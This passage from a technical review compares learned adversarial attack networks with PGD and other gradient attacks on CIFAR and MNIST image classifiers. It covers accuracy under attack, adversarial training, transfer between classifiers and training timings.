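Jiang and colleagues, whose attackers receive the classifier's gradient, found the closest agreement with PGD on images. They trained one classifier jointly with the gradient attacker, which uses one gradient per image, and another with the two-step version, which uses two. They attacked each classifier with its own learned attacker and with several standard methods. The radius was 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. PGD started very close to the clean image and took steps of 0.003.

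| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, trained with gradient attacker | Accuracy, trained with two-step attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.84% | 85.35% |
| Its own learned attacker | 49.68% | 52.71% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.17% | 54.32% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.72% | 52.12% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53.50% | 57.07% |
| 100,000 random perturbations | 82.67% | 83.10% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack is another iterative gradient method, with an objective designed to cause errors. Both learned attackers were stronger than 20-step PGD in this test but weaker than 100-step PGD. The gradient attacker reduced accuracy by about 2.0 percentage points less than 100-step PGD, or 95% as much, and the two-step attacker by about 0.6 points less, or 98% as much. The learned attackers used one or two gradients per image instead of 100.

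This is far better than Wang and Yu's image-only networks did on their PGD-trained classifier. Access to the gradient plausibly explains the difference, since the attacker can use it to see how the loss changes around each image. But the classifiers, attack networks and training methods also differed, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient.

Each classifier in the table had also trained to resist the attacker in the second row, which could make the learned attacker look weaker than it would after further training against the frozen classifier. But PGD had essentially one starting point. Several random starts might have widened its lead, and so might combining the attacks, because two attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. Jiang and colleagues report only the totals, so we can't infer from the 0.6-point gap that the two-step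 attacker and PGD usually reach similar losses on the same image.

Whether the learned attackers outperform PGD depends on how many steps PGD runs. Both outperform it at 20 steps, but PGD lowers accuracy further at 100 steps and outperforms both.

The improvement in Xiong and Hsieh's line-search test, described earlier, came from a hand-designed rule rather than their learned optimiser. The test is still a reason to expect that a learned optimiser could beat ordinary PGD.

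### Classifiers trained against learned attacks

Adversarial training provides another, less direct test, and its results are mixed. If a classifier trained against a learned attack also resists PGD, the learned attack must have covered at least some of the same weaknesses.

Jiang and colleagues found that training against their learned attackers worked better than training against PGD. They took their CIFAR-10 baseline figure from Mądry and colleagues, but for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, they trained the baseline themselves with ten-step PGD. Under 100 steps of PGD, that baseline was 22.06% accurate, compared with 26.69% for the classifier trained with the gradient attacker and 29.75% for the one trained with the two-step attacker. On clean images, these two classifiers were slightly less accurate than the baseline, at 62.18% and 60.95% compared with 62.68%.

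In most of Wang and Yu's comparisons, PGD training produced the more robust classifier. Their attack network received only the image. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under ten-step PGD.

| Data and classifier | PGD training: clean | PGD training: attacked | Joint training: clean | Joint training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, δ = 0.3 | 98.70% | 92.92% | 99.32% | 87.09% |
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 75.30% | 41.16% | 91.08% | 44.28% |
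| CIFAR-10, wide network | 83.50% | 60.15% | 91.32% | 49.55% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 66.68% | 38.36% | 80.21% | 30.27% |

PGD training did best except on the standard network on CIFAR-10, although Wang and Yu write that it did best there too. Joint training was always more accurate on clean images, but its objective gives equal weight to clean and perturbed images, so the gain can't be credited to the learned attack alone.

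The PGD-trained baselines on CIFAR-100 differ by 14.6 points. The classifier in this table kept 38.36% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while the one that Jiang and colleagues trained kept 23.75% under 20 steps. The attacks and classifiers were not identical, but the radii were almost the same and both networks were wide. The difference is larger than the improvement that Jiang and colleagues attribute to learned attackers, so a better-tuned baseline might have reduced or reversed that improvement.

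The two groups also disagree about whether an attack network that receives only the image is useful for training. Jiang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with such an attacker and found that 20-step PGD reduced its accuracy from 94.53% to 0.01%. The jointly trained classifiers in the table kept accuracies of 44.28% and 49.55% at nearly the same radius. They were tested with 10 steps instead of 20, which could explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

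The training method is a more likely explanation. Wang and Yu found that the classifier tended to overpower the attack network when both changed at the same rate. They therefore gave the attack network five gradient steps on each batch for every classifier update, and added a penalty like Hamm and Mehra's to the classifier's loss. On MNIST they used five such rounds per classifier update. They report that step sizes and the number of updates mattered more than the design of the attack network. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had 37.70% accuracy under PGD when trained with an attack network that received only the label, and 35.16% with one that received only noise, compared with about 33.5% for image-based networks in the same experiment. The attacks differed greatly in strength against the undefended classifier, but training with them produced similarly robust classifiers.

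The robustness of the trained classifier is a poor measure of how strong the attack is, partly because a weak attack can still help training and a strong one can fail to help if the classifier can't fit the perturbed data.

Resistance to one learned attack may not extend to other attacks. Hamm and Mehra used their gradient penalty to train classifiers against AttNet. On CIFAR-10, the error under a newly trained AttNet was only 23.9% to 26.6%, depending on the radius, close to the undefended classifier's error on clean images. The error under FGSM was still 73.1% to 77.5%, almost as high as for an undefended classifier. On MNIST, the protection extended better to FGSM, which caused an error of at most 11.6%.

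Jiang and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy of this kind. With a slimmer gradient attacker, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 53.02% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 42.72% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They also used a learned attacker in adversarial interpolation training, a method that perturbs each image by comparing its internal features with those of another image. The resulting classifier had 80.87% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 73.46% under 100 steps of Carlini–Wagner, compared with 75.33% and 61.69% for the original method. The learned attacker helped under every attack they tried, but accuracy kept falling as the attacks changed, so the measured accuracies are unlikely to be close to the worst case.

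Xiong and Hsieh report that training with their learned optimiser consistently gave more robust classifiers than training with PGD. Their preliminary MNIST test supports the idea that a better search for perturbations during training produces a more robust classifier. Replacing PGD's fixed step with line search during training raised accuracy under the stronger, line-search attack from 86.09% to 88.00%.

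In Haldar and Song's two-coordinate experiments, f, the classifier trained against the learned attack, made fewer errors than the PGD-trained f_PGD on circles and streaks under all three attacks, and slightly more on moons. The learned attack was weaker than PGD on circles and streaks, so training against the weaker attack produced the more robust classifier on those two datasets. However, the early stopping of PGD may have put f_PGD at a disadvantage.

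### Why transfer does not measure closeness

An attack transfers if perturbations made for one classifier also fool another. Transfer matters to an attacker who can't access the target, but the worst-case perturbation is defined by the loss of a single classifier. A perturbation that causes a higher loss than another on that classifier can cause a lower loss on a second one.

Suppose the losses of two classifiers have gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the perturbation is limited to δ = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm. The worst-case perturbation for the first classifier is (0.2, 0.2), which raises its loss by 0.6 but the second classifier's by only 0.2. The perturbation (0.2, 0) raises both losses by 0.4, so it is weaker against the first classifier but transfers better to the second.

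Wang and Yu found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. On the undefended classifier it had trained against, their wide image-only network was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 6.08% while PGD left it at 1.32%. On a second classifier with the same design but a different random initialization, the network left accuracy at 14.74%. PGD perturbations made on the second classifier and tested on the first left it at 22.88%. A network that must attack many images with one set of weights may rely on patterns that many classifiers share, while PGD can exploit details of a single classifier.

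Transfer also depends on how vulnerable the second classifier is. The wide network trained against the jointly trained classifier reduced that classifier's accuracy to 53.68%, but it reduced the accuracy of an undefended classifier, which it had never attacked in training, to 46.37%.

This also makes transfer a misleading test of defences. Jiang and colleagues computed ten-step PGD perturbations on one PGD-trained classifier and applied them to others. Accuracy was 65.92% for an undefended classifier and 65.54% for a second PGD-trained classifier. The classifier trained with the slim image-only attacker had the highest accuracy of the three, 67.13%, but this fell to 0.01% when PGD used that classifier's gradients.

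AdvGAN's best-known result comes from the MNIST challenge set up by Mądry and colleagues, where, according to Haldar and Song, it was the best black-box attack. They link this success to their theory of the ideal attack. But the ranking compares AdvGAN with other attacks that lacked access to the target, so it doesn't measure how far AdvGAN was from PGD or from the worst case.

When a learned optimiser such as MAMA is transferred to a new classifier, only its update rule comes from elsewhere. It still receives the new classifier's gradients at every step, so one can compare its losses directly with those of PGD on that classifier.

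### What the timings compare

Speed is even less informative about closeness, since the fastest possible attack returns the clean input unchanged. The timings by Jiang and colleagues include a case that is nearly as extreme. For one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, they measured:

| Training method | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|
| No attack | 106.5 |
| Image-only attacker | 293.7 |
| Gradient attacker | 617.5 |
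| Two-step attacker | 805.1 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1,310.8 |

Training with the image-only attacker was 4.5 times as fast as training with PGD, but it produced the classifier whose accuracy PGD reduced to 0.01%. Training with the gradient attacker was 2.1 times as fast, and with the two-step attacker 1.6 times. Both produced classifiers that substantially resisted PGD.

Even these two speed-ups depend on comparing against PGD with ten steps. Each PGD step added about 120 seconds in this experiment, so the gradient attacker took about as long as four-step PGD, and the two-step attacker about as long as six-step PGD. The fairest baselines would therefore be classifiers trained with four-step and six-step PGD, which Jiang and colleagues do not report.

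Xiong and Hsieh report 268.5 seconds per pass with their recurrent optimiser and 1,972.4 seconds with a convolutional attack network from earlier work. Both are learned attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that learned attacks are faster than PGD. Haldar and Song say that an attack network saves computation in practice but give no timings.

### Comparisons with an exact solver

None of the experiments by Haldar and Song, Hamm and Mehra, Wang and Yu, or Jiang and colleagues compared a learned attack with an exact solver or a proven upper bound on the loss. The strongest reference was FGSM in Hamm and Mehra's experiments and an iterative gradient attack in the others. Comparing against these attacks can prove that a learned attack misses adversarial examples, as it did for AttNet and the image-only networks, but it can't prove that the learned attack has found the worst case.

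Haldar and Song's comparison would have been the easiest to check exactly. Their classifier has only 165 hidden units, and the method of Tjeng and colleagues would need only a small change to handle its leaky ReLU activations, because each consists of two straight pieces. The grid search described earlier would also have worked. Either method would have measured how far PGD and the attack network each fell short of the worst case.
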